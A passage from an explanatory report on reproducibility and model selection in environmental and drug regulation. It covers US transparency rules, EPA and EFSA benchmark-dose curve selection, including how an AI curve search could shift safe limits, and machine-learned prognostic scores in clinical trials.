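Rerunning the original program in the same version of S-Plus would have given 0.41% every time. Reading the code would probably not have revealed the error, since a program that relies on default settings need not mention them. The manufacturer later tightened the defaults, so the same program could give one answer in version 3.4 and another in version 6.1. An auditor therefore needs the software version and the settings, as well as the code, to reproduce such a result. Someone had to fit the model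 another way to find the error, and Dominici's group found it while testing how sensitive its own results were to the choice of model.

The EPA was completing a review of the evidence on particles at the time, as Dominici, McDermott and Hastie (2004) recall in *Improved Semi-Parametric Time Series Models of Air Pollution and Mortality*. Most studies of daily deaths and pollution had used the same type of model, so the agency's summary of the evidence, which it needed before it could revise its limits, came out late. The EPA selected further studies for reanalysis, and in 2003 the Health Effects Institute published the revised estimates for these and for the 90 cities, with commentaries from expert panels.

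### From the Shelby Amendment to the 2021 transparency rule

Before the audit was over, Congress responded to the Six Cities dispute by opening data from federally funded university research to freedom-of-information requests. Senator Richard Shelby had added the provision as one sentence in a 4,000-page budget bill. The Six Cities researchers disagreed about it. Dockery called it "a direct assault on research conducted by universities", because it did not apply to privately funded studies. Ware thought that, in principle, others should be able to examine government-funded research.

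The Information Quality Act followed in 2000, and the White House budget office issued guidelines under it in 2002 that apply to all federal agencies. When an agency publishes influential scientific information, it must disclose enough about the data and methods for qualified outsiders to reproduce the analysis. If privacy or another strong interest prevents that, the agency must carry out especially rigorous robustness checks and document them. Krewski's team had run similar checks on the Six Cities study.

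In 2018 the EPA proposed a transparency rule that went further, and it issued the final version on 6 January 2021, two weeks before a change of president. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the rule required the agency to give less weight to a study if its underlying data were not publicly available.

John Graham, a former White House regulatory chief who supported the rule, applauded Harvard for giving its data to HEI. But 15 years later he was still frustrated that the data were not public, when governments around the world were basing multibillion-dollar decisions on them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, said the rule aimed to make more of the EPA's data and models available for independent validation over time, within the limits of privacy law. In a 2018 statement to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, a supporter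 added that the head of the EPA could waive some of the requirements to avoid excluding studies the agency had long relied on.

Critics replied that the rule would penalise good studies because their researchers had kept promises to participants. In its comments on the proposal, the Health Effects Institute argued that the best reviews use the full range of studies and don't exclude strong ones because of a single feature of data access. It also warned that researchers would face substantial costs that the EPA had not counted. HEI's own audit supports its case, since it had shown that outsiders can check a study thoroughly without publishing its records. But Graham's complaint also has some merit, because a trusted third party answers only the questions it thinks to ask, and a critic with a different question has to persuade someone to reopen the files.

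The rule lasted 26 days, and the courts never settled this argument. In late January 2021 Brian Morris, a federal judge in Montana, found that the rule was substantive, meaning that it did more than arrange the agency's internal procedures. The EPA had therefore been wrong to bring it into force immediately. E&E News' *Judge scraps Trump's 'secret science' rule* reports that he also expressed "significant doubt" about whether the agency had issued it properly. The EPA, by then under President Biden, told the court that it had lacked the authority to make the rule and asked the court to annul it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Montana did so on 1 February in *Environmental Defense Fund v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2021).

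### "Gold Standard Science"

President Trump returned to the subject in May 2025 with an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). It applies to all agencies and lists nine principles. Under these principles, science should be reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, collaborative, sceptical of its own assumptions, and structured so that evidence could disprove its hypotheses. It should also undergo unbiased peer review, treat negative results as useful, and be free of conflicts of interest.

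The order's most concrete requirement is that agencies publish the data, analyses and models, including models' source code where applicable, behind scientific information that will clearly and substantially affect important policies or private decisions. This applies only to material that an agency has and can practicably release, and laws and policies that protect personal or confidential business information take precedence. Models that an agency uses to choose enforcement targets are exempt. Officials must also document how uncertainty carries through a model to its final result.

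The order tells agencies to weigh each piece of evidence by its quality but, unlike the 2021 rule, does not tell them to give less weight to studies with private data. It lists "transparency and reliability of data" among the factors to consider. An agency could use that phrase to discount a study like Six Cities, or could decide that an independent audit satisfies it. In September 2025 the EPA proposed adding the order's definition of the weight of evidence to its procedure for evaluating the risks of chemicals already on the market.

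The most disputed part of the order is who makes such judgements. In each agency, a senior appointee, usually a political one, is responsible for the process that handles alleged violations and corrects scientific information. The appointee may consult scientists when setting up that process but doesn't have to. David Michaels and Wendy Wagner argued in *Science* that this lets appointees override agency scientists, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump's "gold standard science" order gives politics control over public health*. Gehrke and Pacenza (2026), in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising "Gold Standard" Suppression*, say agencies have since cited the standard to justify removing scientific information from public view and casting doubt on established findings.

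Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has defended the arrangement. He argues that people appointed to represent the public should help direct taxpayer-funded research, according to the American Institute of Physics' news service.

The critics' worry applies less to principles anyone can check, such as publishing code, than to those that require judgement, such as being sceptical enough of a study's own assumptions, where it matters a good deal who decides. As a safeguard, Lupia, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *A Response to OSTP Agency Guidance for Implementing Gold Standard Science*, suggest that agencies apply the principles mainly to findings supported by several kinds of study, since the individual studies linking smoking to lung cancer might not each have met all nine. They also suggest holding criticism of a study to the same standard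 as the study itself. Their other recommendations include spot checks of reproducibility and rewards for people who find errors.

The EPA has been slow to turn the order into working rules. In its first report, *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026), published in January, the agency said it "strives to provide data, code, models" and enough documentation for the public to reproduce its results and try other assumptions. It had also placed some confidential data in a secure enclave, where approved users can work with records the agency cannot publish. The EPA's second *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* report (2026), posted in September, covers the six months to the end of January. The agency was still developing metrics, general staff training and agency-wide guidance. It listed some uses of AI, such as classifying streams and sorting scientific literature, but set no requirements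 for statistical models that an AI system finds by searching.

### How far the rules reach

Some of these rules would have helped with the 2002 software error, which was discovered through a comparison with a second method. The OSTP (2025) guidance that accompanied the executive order defines reproducibility as the ability of independent researchers to test a hypothesis "through multiple methods" and reach consistent results. This requires much more than computational reproducibility.

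None of the rules clearly requires a record of the search behind a model. The executive order covers models and analyses that an agency "used to generate" its information. If the EPA ran an AI search itself, those words could arguably cover the whole search, but the more natural reading covers only the final model and its code. The principle on negative results comes closer, since OSTP wants researchers to document and share findings that fail to support a hypothesis. That would cover a study that found no effect, but it is less clear that it would cover the versions of a regression that an analyst or a program tried and discarded before the final one.

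The order also forbids officials from knowingly relying on falsified research, and its definition of falsification includes omitting results so that the record misrepresents the research. A sponsor who deliberately hid unfavourable models might meet this definition. But the definition excludes honest error, so it would probably not cover a sponsor who submitted the model selected by an AI search in good faith.

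A more basic gap is that the order binds only agency staff and, where practicable, contractors, and requires disclosure only of what the agency possesses. If a company or a university group ran 900 models and sent the EPA one, the agency could publish everything it held on the analysis without revealing that the other 899 existed.

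## How environmental agencies choose a dose-response model

To work out how much of a chemical people can safely take in, EPA analysts usually fit a standard set of curves to the results of an animal experiment and follow a written rule to choose one. The rule leaves them much less room for a hidden specification search than they would have in an air-pollution study, which gives the EPA some protection that doesn't depend on disclosure.

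### From an animal experiment to a safe level

Toxicologists traditionally started from the highest dose at which an experiment showed no harmful effect. That dose has to be one of the few the experimenters tested. A small experiment is also more likely to miss a real effect, so this method tends to give a more lenient result when the evidence is weak.

Benchmark dose modelling uses the results at every dose. The analyst fits a curve to them and finds the benchmark dose, the dose that would raise risk by a set amount. The EPA's current instructions are in its *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012).

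For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an animal develops a tumour, agencies usually measure the increase as extra risk. If P(*d*) is the share of animals affected at dose *d*, then

extra risk = [P(*d*) − P(0)] / [1 − P(0)].

The denominator of extra risk is the share of animals that would have stayed healthy without the chemical. If 2% of unexposed animals have the condition, an extra risk of 10% means that 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10, or 11.8%, have it at the benchmark dose. Analysts often use 10% because it is close to the smallest increase that most animal experiments can detect. Under the guidance, they should always report the benchmark dose for a 10% extra risk, but they may base the safe level on another percentage if they justify it.

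EPA's *Draft Benchmark Dose Modeling Results for o-Dichlorobenzene* (2026), released in April, contains a typical dataset. Male mice breathed this industrial chemical for 13 weeks, in groups of ten, and pathologists looked for protein droplets in the lining of the nose. They found them in none of the unexposed mice, three of the ten at 2.025 parts per million (ppm), eight at 4.05 ppm and eight at 8.1 ppm. The EPA selected the curve

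P(*d*) = 1 − exp(−0.2465 × *d*).

Setting P(*d*) to 10% gives *d* = −ln(0.9) / 0.2465, or 0.427 ppm. With only ten mice in a group, chance could easily have changed the counts, so the agency uses the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, which is 0.289 ppm. To set a safe level, agencies divide this lower limit by uncertainty factors, which allow for differences between animals and people and among people. Raising the lower limit therefore makes the standard laxer.

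The lowest dose any mouse received is almost five times the benchmark dose in this example. The data provide little information about the response at such a low dose, so the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

### The EPA's rule

In its 2012 guidance, the EPA prefers a curve based on how the chemical acts in the body. Analysts seldom have one, and the guidance calls modelling without it "largely a curve-fitting exercise". The EPA's free software, BMDS, supplies the curves, and the agency's *Benchmark Dose Models Included in BMDS* lists them.

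The analyst first drops every curve with a goodness-of-fit p-value below 0.1. A small p-value counts against a curve because the data would be unlikely to fall so far from the curve if it were right. The analyst also drops curves that visibly miss the responses at low doses.

The next step is to compare the lower limits from the curves that remain. If they are "sufficiently close", the analyst may take the curve with the lowest Akaike information criterion (AIC):

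AIC = 2*p* − 2*L*,

where *p* is the number of parameters the analyst estimated and *L* is the logarithm of the probability of the data under the fitted curve. A better fit lowers the AIC and an extra parameter raises it. If the lower limits are far apart, the choice of curve is driving the answer, and the analyst may take the lowest limit as a cautious estimate. The guidance describes these last criteria as "necessarily somewhat arbitrary".

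The guidance illustrates the cautious choice with an experiment in which three fits passed the first step. The fit with the lowest AIC, 173.6, gave a lower limit of 5.2. Another had an only slightly worse AIC, 175.3, and gave a lower limit of 1.7. Because the limits differed about fourfold, the guidance recommends 1.7.

The guidance doesn't specify how close the limits must be to count as close. EPA's *Model Recommendations and Decision Logic*, part of the software's manual, sets the default at threefold. The first of the manual's two descriptions of the rule is backwards, since it selects the lowest limit when the limits are close. The o-dichlorobenzene results show that the software itself follows the guidance.

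In that case the software fitted eleven curves, two of which failed the goodness-of-fit test. Two others, the log-logistic and the log-probit, fitted well but gave lower limits on the benchmark dose of 0.147 and 0.018 ppm. The software set them aside because both limits were more than ten times below the lowest dose tested. The log-probit also failed a second test, because its limit was more than 20 times below its benchmark dose. The remaining seven gave limits between 0.204 and 0.289 ppm, well within a threefold range. Six of them reduced to the same curve on these data and so shared the lowest AIC. The EPA used their limit of 0.289 ppm.

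If the log-probit curve had been kept, the limits would have spanned a factor of 16 and the rule would have selected 0.018 ppm. There is a good case for dropping a limit more than 100 times below any dose a mouse received, since it depends more on the formula than on the mouse data. But the 2012 guidance contains neither of the tests that removed it. The manual attributes both to general EPA practice and calls them "more open to user discretion". Switching off the tenfold test alone would restore only the log-logistic curve and leave the answer at 0.289 ppm. An analyst who switched off both tests after seeing the results could lower the answer sixteenfold without adding any new curves.

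### Averaging the curves

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides, additives and contaminants in food for the EU, prefers not to choose a single dose-response model. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) sets out EFSA's current method and lists eight curves for yes-or-no outcomes. For continuous measurements, such as organ weight, it combines the same eight shapes with two assumptions about how animals given the same dose vary, which makes 16 models.

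EFSA's method is Bayesian. Each curve starts with a prior probability of being the right one, equal for all curves by default, and the data raise or lower it. For each curve *k*, the analyst also calculates a probability distribution *g*ₖ for the benchmark dose. The final distribution is the weighted average

*g*(benchmark dose) = Σ πₖ × *g*ₖ(benchmark dose),

where πₖ is the probability of curve *k* after seeing the data. The lower limit is the dose with 5% of this averaged distribution below it. A curve that fits almost as well as the best one still counts, whereas under the EPA's rule it can drop out because its AIC is a fraction of a point higher.

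The EPA has software that averages dose-response models for yes-or-no outcomes. Outside experts reviewed it in 2018, and the agency revised it in response, according to *External Review of Bayesian Models and Model Averaging Software* (2018). But the EPA's manual page *Bayesian Dichotomous Analysis, including Model Averaging* states that the agency offers no technical guidance on the method, and the agency's 2012 benchmark dose guidance still encourages users to select one well-fitting, plausible curve.

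### A fifth curve from an AI search

The following example, with made-up numbers, shows how each approach handles a curve that an AI system has found. Suppose an analyst fits four standard curves to data from one experiment, with doses in milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day.

| Curve | Goodness-of-fit p-value | AIC | Benchmark dose | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 0.55 | 151.6 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
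| Gamma | 0.45 | 152.0 | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| Log-logistic | 0.37 | 152.4 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Logistic | 0.02 | 157.9 | 15.0 | 12.0 |

Under the EPA's rule, the logistic curve fails the first test. The lower limits from the other three curves are within a factor of 1.65 of each other, so the agency would choose the Weibull curve, which has the lowest AIC, and use its lower limit of 6.0.

A simple approximation of EFSA's full averaging calculation weights each curve in proportion to exp(−AIC/2) and assumes that the uncertainty in each benchmark dose is lognormal. This gives an averaged lower limit of about 5.2, with the logistic curve receiving only 2% of the weight.

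Now the chemical's manufacturer asks an optimising AI system for the best-fitting curve. The system tries several thousand formulas and returns one with the same number of parameters as the Weibull curve, a p-value of 0.74, an AIC of 151.0, a benchmark dose of 13.0 and a lower limit of 11.0.

If the EPA accepts this curve as a candidate, the limits run from 4.0 to 11.0, a factor of 2.75. They still count as close, so the EPA chooses the curve with the lowest AIC, and the lower limit rises from 6.0 to 11.0. An improvement of 0.6 in AIC has nearly doubled the exposure that the agency would consider safe, although the data are only 1.35 times as probable under the new curve as under the Weibull. The EPA's manual describes a ratio below 3.2 as "not worth mentioning" in comparisons of Bayesian models.

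If the new curve's lower limit were 13.0 instead, the limits would differ by a factor of 3.25, so the EPA's rule would select the lowest one, 4.0. The manufacturer would then face a stricter standard than if it had submitted nothing. No added curve can push the result above 12.0 as long as the log-logistic curve stays in the analysis and nobody changes the threefold setting.

Averaging is less sensitive to one extra curve. The AI system's curve gets the largest weight, 35%, yet the averaged lower limit rises only from 5.2 to about 5.7. The lowest 5% of the averaged distribution comes almost entirely from the stricter curves, so the averaged limit barely depends on whether the new curve's own limit is 11.0 or 13.0. But if each curve starts with an equal prior weight, ten near-copies of the new curve would together receive 84% of the weight and raise the averaged limit to about 7.8. Under the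 EPA's rule, ten copies would have no more effect than one.

If the agency accepts only the four standard curves, the search does not change the limits, which stay at 6.0 and 5.2. EFSA comes closer to requiring a fixed set of curves than the EPA does. More and colleagues consider their eight curves varied enough that at least one should fit, and say that adding similar ones does not improve the analysis. EPA's 2012 guidance says that outcomes and dose-response shapes are too diverse for it to specify a small set of models, and its flow chart includes a step for deciding whether to consider another model. In practice, the EPA's list consists of the models in its software, but the guidance does not forbid others.

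### Why it helps to name the curves in advance

Gelman and Loken object that, for many analyses, nobody knows what the researchers would have done with different data. A reviewer can find out if the list of curves and the rule for selecting one are fixed. The reviewer simulates thousands of experiments with a known benchmark dose, applies the rule to each, and counts how often the lower limit exceeds that dose. The target is 5%, but the actual rate may be higher because the usual confidence limit treats the selected curve as if it had been chosen in advance. To test an open-ended AI search the same way, the reviewer would need the AI system and its instructions to have been preserved.

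A fixed list of models matters most when the data are thin at low doses. The EPA's guidance describes experiments in which even the lowest dose affects far more animals than the benchmark level, and higher doses barely increase the response. The EPA warns that an analyst could, in principle, find curves that put the benchmark dose almost anywhere below the lowest dose tested, and could not use goodness of fit to choose between them. A person would need patience and some mathematical skill to exploit this, but an optimising AI system could start from the benchmark dose its user wants, whether to support a looser or a stricter standard, and search for a well-fitting formula that gives it.

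Even with approved curves, someone still has to decide which study and outcome to use, how much extra risk to allow, and whether to leave out a dose group. In one of the guidance's examples, no version of the preferred curve fitted until the analyst dropped the highest dose, where many animals had died early. Dropping it raised the lower limit from 46.2 to 61.6 ppm. The guidance allows this when the fit is poor, but not to improve an adequate fit, and calls for results with and without the dropped group.

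Users can also change the software's threefold threshold to anything from zero to 10,000. At 10,000, the software will almost always select the model with the lowest AIC. It saves the settings with the results, and the manual tells users to report any changes. An AI system could still try thousands of combinations of outcomes, dose groups and settings, using only approved curves, and report only the last combination.

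The o-dichlorobenzene draft partly serves as a search log. For each dataset, it shows every curve the software fitted, including rejected ones, with their AICs and lower limits. The contents list nine attempts for one liver enzyme in the blood: with all the data, without the 1 ppm group, and without one outlying value, each under three assumptions about how the measurements vary. But when one of those assumptions passes its test, the EPA's practice is to show only the results for that one.

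### When the best curve is not on the list

A closed list of models may exclude a better one. The standard curves are convenient formulas that aren't derived from the biology of a particular chemical, and each of EFSA's eight can only rise or only fall as the dose increases. An AI system that combined the animal data with measurements of how the body absorbs and breaks down a chemical might find a more accurate model. The EPA ranks biologically based models above curve-fitting in its own guidance, so it would have little reason to object in principle.

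For a typical animal experiment, though, restricting analysts to the list probably does little harm. The parameters that shape a curve normally cannot outnumber the dose groups, of which there are often four or five, so the data limit how much detail any model can learn. To check whether the list has failed, EFSA compares the best curve on it with a "full model" that matches the average response in every dose group exactly. If the best curve fits much worse, the analyst has to find out why. This check cannot detect a wrong shape between or below the tested doses. A better-fitting formula from an AI system cannot show whether the shape there is right either, because it is fitted to the same few points.

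The case for a new curve therefore has to rest on evidence from outside the dataset. EPA's *Guidance on the Development, Evaluation, and Application of Environmental Models* (2009) recommends peer review, comparison with observations, and sensitivity and uncertainty analysis for environmental models in general. EPA's *Model Evaluation*, a web page about the draft, reports an expert panel's advice that every regulatory model should have an evaluation plan covering its whole life. The plan's rigor should depend on the model's complexity, the precedent it would set, whether earlier evaluations still apply, and the likely effects of the decision. A new formula from an AI system has no earlier evaluations, and accepting it would set a precedent for other companies with similar systems. The 2012 guidance adds that someone should test whether specially written programs calculate confidence limits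 correctly.

EFSA's method lets analysts use prior information from earlier studies about the benchmark dose, which can help a great deal. *A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts, 2026) reports a case in which a prior built from several historical studies improved the estimate. But a prior centred on the wrong dose can bias the result, so More and colleagues want analysts to decide before running the analysis whether to use one. They say that deciding afterwards could count as "data snooping".

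An agency could apply the same order to new curves. The developer would lock the formula, then fit it to experiments that were not used in the search, preferably ones with many low doses. Reviewers could leave the low-dose results out of the fit and check whether the new curve predicted them better than the standard curves. If it did, the agency could add the curve to the list for later assessments. This would be slow, and the agency would probably have to keep the standard result for the chemical that prompted the search. In the meantime, the manufacturer could submit both results so reviewers could see how much of the difference came from the new formula.

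## Machine-learned prognostic scores in clinical trials

A dose-response curve from an AI search can directly change a safety limit, so an agency needs outside evidence before relying on it. A model from an equally large search needs much less checking when a sponsor uses it in a randomised trial. The model predicts how each patient would do without the new drug, and the trial's statisticians use the predictions only to reduce random noise in the comparison between groups.

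The company Unlearn sells a version of this called PROCOVA (prognostic covariate adjustment). EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) accepts it for the main analysis of mid- and late-stage trials whose outcome is a continuous measurement, such as a score on a memory test.

PROCOVA has three steps. A developer first trains a model on past patients who received a placebo or standard care. The model then uses measurements taken before treatment to predict each new patient's outcome, and this prediction is the patient's prognostic score. The trial's statisticians estimate how strongly the scores will correlate with the actual outcomes to decide how many patients to enrol. When the trial ends, they compare the groups using an ordinary linear regression that includes the score as a covariate.

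Any kind of model can produce the prognostic score. Unlearn demonstrated the method with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and with a deep learning model. It trained both on records of people with Alzheimer's disease and used them to reanalyse a finished trial. A model could take in a brain scan or a whole genome, but only one number per patient enters the regression. Unlearn calls the full forecast for a patient a "digital twin", and the score is the average of that forecast (Fisher, 2024, *US FDA comments on Unlearn's PROCOVA methodology*).

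### Why a poor score cannot imitate a drug effect

The regression is

outcome = α + τ × treatment + β × score + error,

where treatment is 1 for the drug and 0 for placebo, and τ is the drug's effect. Fitting it by least squares gives

estimated τ = difference in mean outcome − estimated β × difference in mean score.

In an invented Alzheimer's trial, higher scores mean worse memory. Scores rise by 6.0 points in the placebo group and 5.0 in the drug group, so the drug appears to reduce the decline by 1.0 point. But by chance the drug group contained sicker people, and the model had predicted a decline of 6.1 points for that group and 5.6 for the placebo group. If β is 0.8, this imbalance accounts for 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points, and the adjusted estimate is a reduction of 1.4 points.

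In another trial, chance could produce the opposite imbalance. Over many randomisations, the difference in mean score averages zero because chance alone decides who gets the drug. The same is true of any number fixed before treatment, even one unrelated to the outcome. If the score does not predict the outcome, the regression will usually estimate a β near zero, which makes the correction very small.

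A reversed score would do no harm here, unlike the reversed labels at Duke. The regression estimates β from the trial's own data, so β would be negative and the score would work just as well.

The trial's false positive rate does not depend on how the developer found the model. A developer could try 10,000 models on historical data and keep the best one without raising that rate, so a reviewer does not need a log of the search to trust the p-value. The EMA agrees that error control is "not dependent on the choice or performance of the prognostic model". A poor model reduces precision, which mostly hurts the sponsor.

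The reviewer needs proof that the sponsor locked the model before unblinding. Suppose a sponsor whose drug has no effect can choose, after seeing the results, between the unadjusted analysis and one adjusted for a score that correlates at 0.5 with the outcome. The two test statistics correlate at √0.75, or 0.87, and reporting the better one raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 7%. Choosing among many scores would raise it further.

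The score must also use only information from before treatment. In the tirzepatide trial, adjusting participants' final weights for their weights at week 12 would have hidden much of the drug's effect, because the drug had already changed their weights by then.

Finally, the argument depends on randomisation, which would be lost if digital twins replaced placebo patients altogether, as some developers would like. If the model predicted a seven-point decline for patients who would have declined by six on placebo, a useless drug would appear to prevent one point of decline. The FDA's cancer centre is open to considering such replacements but not ready to endorse them fully, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA 'Thinking Deeply' On 'Digital Twins' As Placebo Control*.

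For small trials, the EMA wants tests based on the t-distribution, which allows for uncertainty about how much outcomes vary. It also warns that a complicated score can produce outliers that pull the regression line, and that the false positive rate can rise if the groups differ in size and the score predicts better in one than in the other. Standard errors that allow for unequal variation fix the last problem.

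### How many patients a score saves

If the score has correlation ρ with the outcome, it accounts for a share ρ² of the variance in outcomes. Adjusting for the score therefore multiplies the variance of the estimated drug effect by 1 − ρ². At ρ = 0.5 this factor is 0.75, so 300 patients give the precision that 400 would give without adjustment.

This calculation assumes that outcomes vary equally in both groups, that the score predicts equally well in both, that the drug's effect does not depend on the score, and that the trial is fairly large. It also assumes that the planners guessed the correlation ρ correctly. The table shows how power changes if they enrol 300 patients expecting ρ to be 0.5 and the actual value is different. Power is the chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size, and the target here is 80%.

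| Actual correlation | Patients needed for 80% power | Power with 300 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 68% |
| 0.3 | 364 | 72% |
| 0.4 | 336 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 300 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 144 | 98% |

Using AI to search for a model makes a bad estimate of its correlation more likely, because the chosen model's correlation will usually be too high on the data used to choose it. The EMA therefore supports measuring the correlation on separate historical data, though it acknowledges that suitable data may not exist.

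Unlearn also multiplies the measured correlation by a deflation factor, λ. Its rule of thumb is to set λ near 1 if the model has been tested extensively on outside data, and perhaps at 0.5 if the developer built and tested it on the same dataset. With a measured correlation of 0.5, the trial needs 319 patients if λ is 0.9 and 375 if λ is 0.5. The EMA noted that Unlearn gave no clear reason for using 0.9 in its Alzheimer's example, and said it would prefer to see how the sample size changes under a range of assumptions.

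The saving is also smaller when compared with a trial that already adjusts for baseline covariates, as statisticians commonly do. If patients' memory scores at the start of the trial correlate at 0.4 with the outcome, adjusting for those scores alone reduces the trial to 336 patients. A machine-learned score with a correlation of 0.5 then saves 36 patients, rather than the 100 it would save compared with no adjustment. The EMA wants sponsors to justify an advantage over such simple adjustment, and expects one only where the relationship between covariates and outcome is nonlinear.

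A cautious sponsor could still enrol all 400 patients and use the score to raise power from 80% to 90%. The FDA leans towards this approach and told Unlearn that calculating sample size without adjustment is often conservative and usually good practice.

### What the agencies have accepted

The EMA's approval is narrower than Unlearn's advertising might suggest. It covers the regression and the planning method but no procedure for building the model, because the agency could not tell in advance whether prediction would work in every disease. It excludes non-linear models and models in which the drug's effect varies with a covariate. The agency also objected that Unlearn's demonstration left out patients who had dropped out, an omission it would not accept in a real submission.

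The FDA declined to admit PROCOVA to a pilot programme for novel methods, saying that existing guidance already covered it. In a letter that Fisher reproduces, the FDA wrote that adjusting for a prespecified score is valid if the developer derived the score from independent outside data. It added that PROCOVA "may or may not" be more precise than ordinary adjustment.

The FDA's 2023 guidance, *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products*, explicitly excludes machine-learning methods. The FDA's position is still consistent with the guidance if the machine learning ends before the trial analysis begins, because the analysis is then a regression with one covariate. According to the guidance, a linear regression gives a valid estimate of the average effect even if it describes the relationship between covariates and outcome poorly.

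The FDA has asked for more than validity requires. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's evolving regulatory framework for AI use in drug device clinical trials* describes a sponsor that got permission to use digital twins in an exploratory phase 2 analysis and possibly in the main phase 3 analysis. The FDA asked whether the training data represented the patients the sponsor planned to enrol, and wanted evidence that the model gave consistent scores for the same patient. Consistency also matters for auditing because, if scores change from run to run, someone could rerun the model after unblinding until the result improved, without changing its code.

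European regulators sound less enthusiastic than they did in 2022. In May 2026 some of their statisticians met representatives of EFSPI, a federation of drug-industry statisticians. According to EFSPI's minutes (EFSPI, 2026), the regulators had received few submissions with such scores and considered the scores a problem because they are "not interpretable". They worried about each company inventing its own score, and doubted whether covariates should be used to reduce sample sizes at all, since a trial must also be large enough to study safety and subgroups.

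The industry statisticians asked why anyone needs to interpret a score whose only purpose is precision. They also argued that a score lets a sponsor run a smaller trial without narrowing the entry criteria or changing the outcome. They are right about the false positive rate, because randomisation controls it even when nobody understands the score. The regulators' point about safety is also sound, and a more interpretable score would not answer it. One industry proposal was for companies to jointly develop and publish common scores, which would at least reduce the number that reviewers have to learn about.

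### What the plan has to fix

ICH's guideline on trial statistics, E9, strongly advises sponsors to prespecify the main features of the analysis, including how it will account for covariates. It also cautions against adjusting for anything measured after randomisation. The FDA's 2023 guidance asks sponsors to specify the detailed procedures as well, before anyone unblinds comparative data. The FDA's summary of that guidance adds that these details should be in the protocol or the statistical analysis plan.

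For a machine-learned score, the details should include the model's code and parameters, its inputs, and a rule for patients with missing inputs. Unlearn's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the company prespecifies parameters and code. A sponsor could also deposit the locked file with the agency before unblinding, so a reviewer can recalculate every score.

ICH's addendum to E9 requires a precisely defined estimand, and adjusting for covariates can change it when the outcome is yes or no. The FDA gives a hypothetical example in which half the patients carry a biomarker. Among carriers, 80% succeed on the drug and 33.3% on placebo. Among the other patients, 25% and 4% do. The odds ratio, which divides the odds of success on the drug by the odds on placebo, is 8.0 in each half. In the whole population, where 52.5% and 18.7% succeed, it is 4.8.

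Both figures can be correct because they measure different effects. A sponsor that added a strong prognostic score to a logistic regression could report a larger odds ratio for the same drug in the same patients. The FDA therefore wants the plan to specify whether the target is the effect within groups of similar patients or across the population. The two effects are the same for a difference in means from the simple linear model PROCOVA uses.

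### When the model learns from the trial itself

PROCOVA needs a large set of data from past patients who resemble the new ones, and for many diseases no such data exist. Even where they do, the score is locked and cannot adapt to the trial's patients. The EMA calls this a drawback because the weights that suit the historical patients may not suit those in the trial. Organisers of a 2025 EFSPI workshop asked a panel what to do when existing knowledge does not point to a few strong covariates.

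One answer is to let an algorithm learn the model from the trial's own data. Super Learner, for instance, starts with a list of candidate algorithms, such as linear regression and random forests. It compares them by cross-validation and builds the weighted combination that predicts best.

Targeted maximum likelihood estimation turns such predictions into an estimate of the drug's effect. The analyst predicts every patient's outcome twice, once as if the patient had received the drug and once as if on placebo, then adjusts the predictions slightly so that model errors affect the estimate less, and averages the differences. The FDA's 2023 guidance calls a simpler version without this adjustment reliable for yes-or-no outcomes, but the version it describes uses a prespecified logistic regression to make the predictions.

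Learning a prognostic score from the trial's own data brings back overfitting. Suppose a trial has 400 patients and 100 covariates, none of them related to the outcome. A regression on all 100 will still appear to explain about a quarter of the variation in the outcome. If a program calculates the standard error from the remaining variation, as though the predictions had been fixed in advance, the standard error will be a quarter too small, and the false positive rate will be about 14% instead of 5%. Textbook formulas correct for this in ordinary regression, but no equally simple correction exists for a random forest.

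Cross-fitting reduces the effects of overfitting. The analyst divides the patients into, say, five groups and predicts each group's outcomes with a model trained only on the other four. A chance pattern in one patient's data therefore cannot help predict that patient's outcome. In large trials, this usually gives valid standard errors if the algorithms predict reasonably well.

With these methods, the sponsor cannot write the final model into the plan because it does not exist until the data arrive. The sponsor can still prespecify the procedure that will produce it: the candidate algorithms and their settings, the number of groups, the software version, the formula for the standard error, and what to do if an algorithm fails to run. The plan should also fix the random seed, the starting number from which a program generates its random choices. Each seed divides the patients differently and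 gives a slightly different p-value, so an analyst free to change the seed could try new ones until the p-value was favorable.

Fixing the procedure also answers Gelman and Loken's objection, because anyone who has the program can run it on other data and see what it selects.

The FDA has not settled how far sponsors may go in using machine-learned prognostic scores. It asks them to discuss "data-adaptive covariate selection" with the reviewers responsible for their product, and its separate draft framework for AI models does not replace that discussion. An AI agent that writes and revises its own models is even harder to assess, because no theorem gives its false positive rate and the rate has to be measured.

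### The precedent in adaptive trials

Drug regulators already accept adaptive designs, in which the sponsor plans in advance to change the trial in response to early results, for example by dropping one of two doses or enrolling more patients. The rules are in FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), an ICH draft that the FDA lists as "Not for implementation". E20 was not among the guidelines that ICH adopted or reported progress on in June 2026, according to *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026).

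If a sponsor changes the sample size in response to the early estimate of the drug's effect and then analyses the trial without accounting for the change, the false positive rate can more than double. Statisticians have methods that correct for many such designs. For others, they have to simulate the whole trial thousands of times with a drug that has no effect and count how often the result is a false positive.

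Under the draft, estimating a false positive rate by simulation may take 100,000 or more repetitions. The sponsor should record the seed and, for custom software, submit the code with instructions for running it. Sponsors must also justify their assumptions, such as those about dropout and how much outcomes vary, because no one can simulate every situation in which a drug has no effect. ICH expects additional justification when the case for a design rests on simulation.

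E20 concerns changes to the trial rather than the choice of regression, but its reasoning applies to both. If the rule for choosing a regression is fixed, a reviewer can test the rule without knowing which regression will result.

### Shuffling the treatment labels

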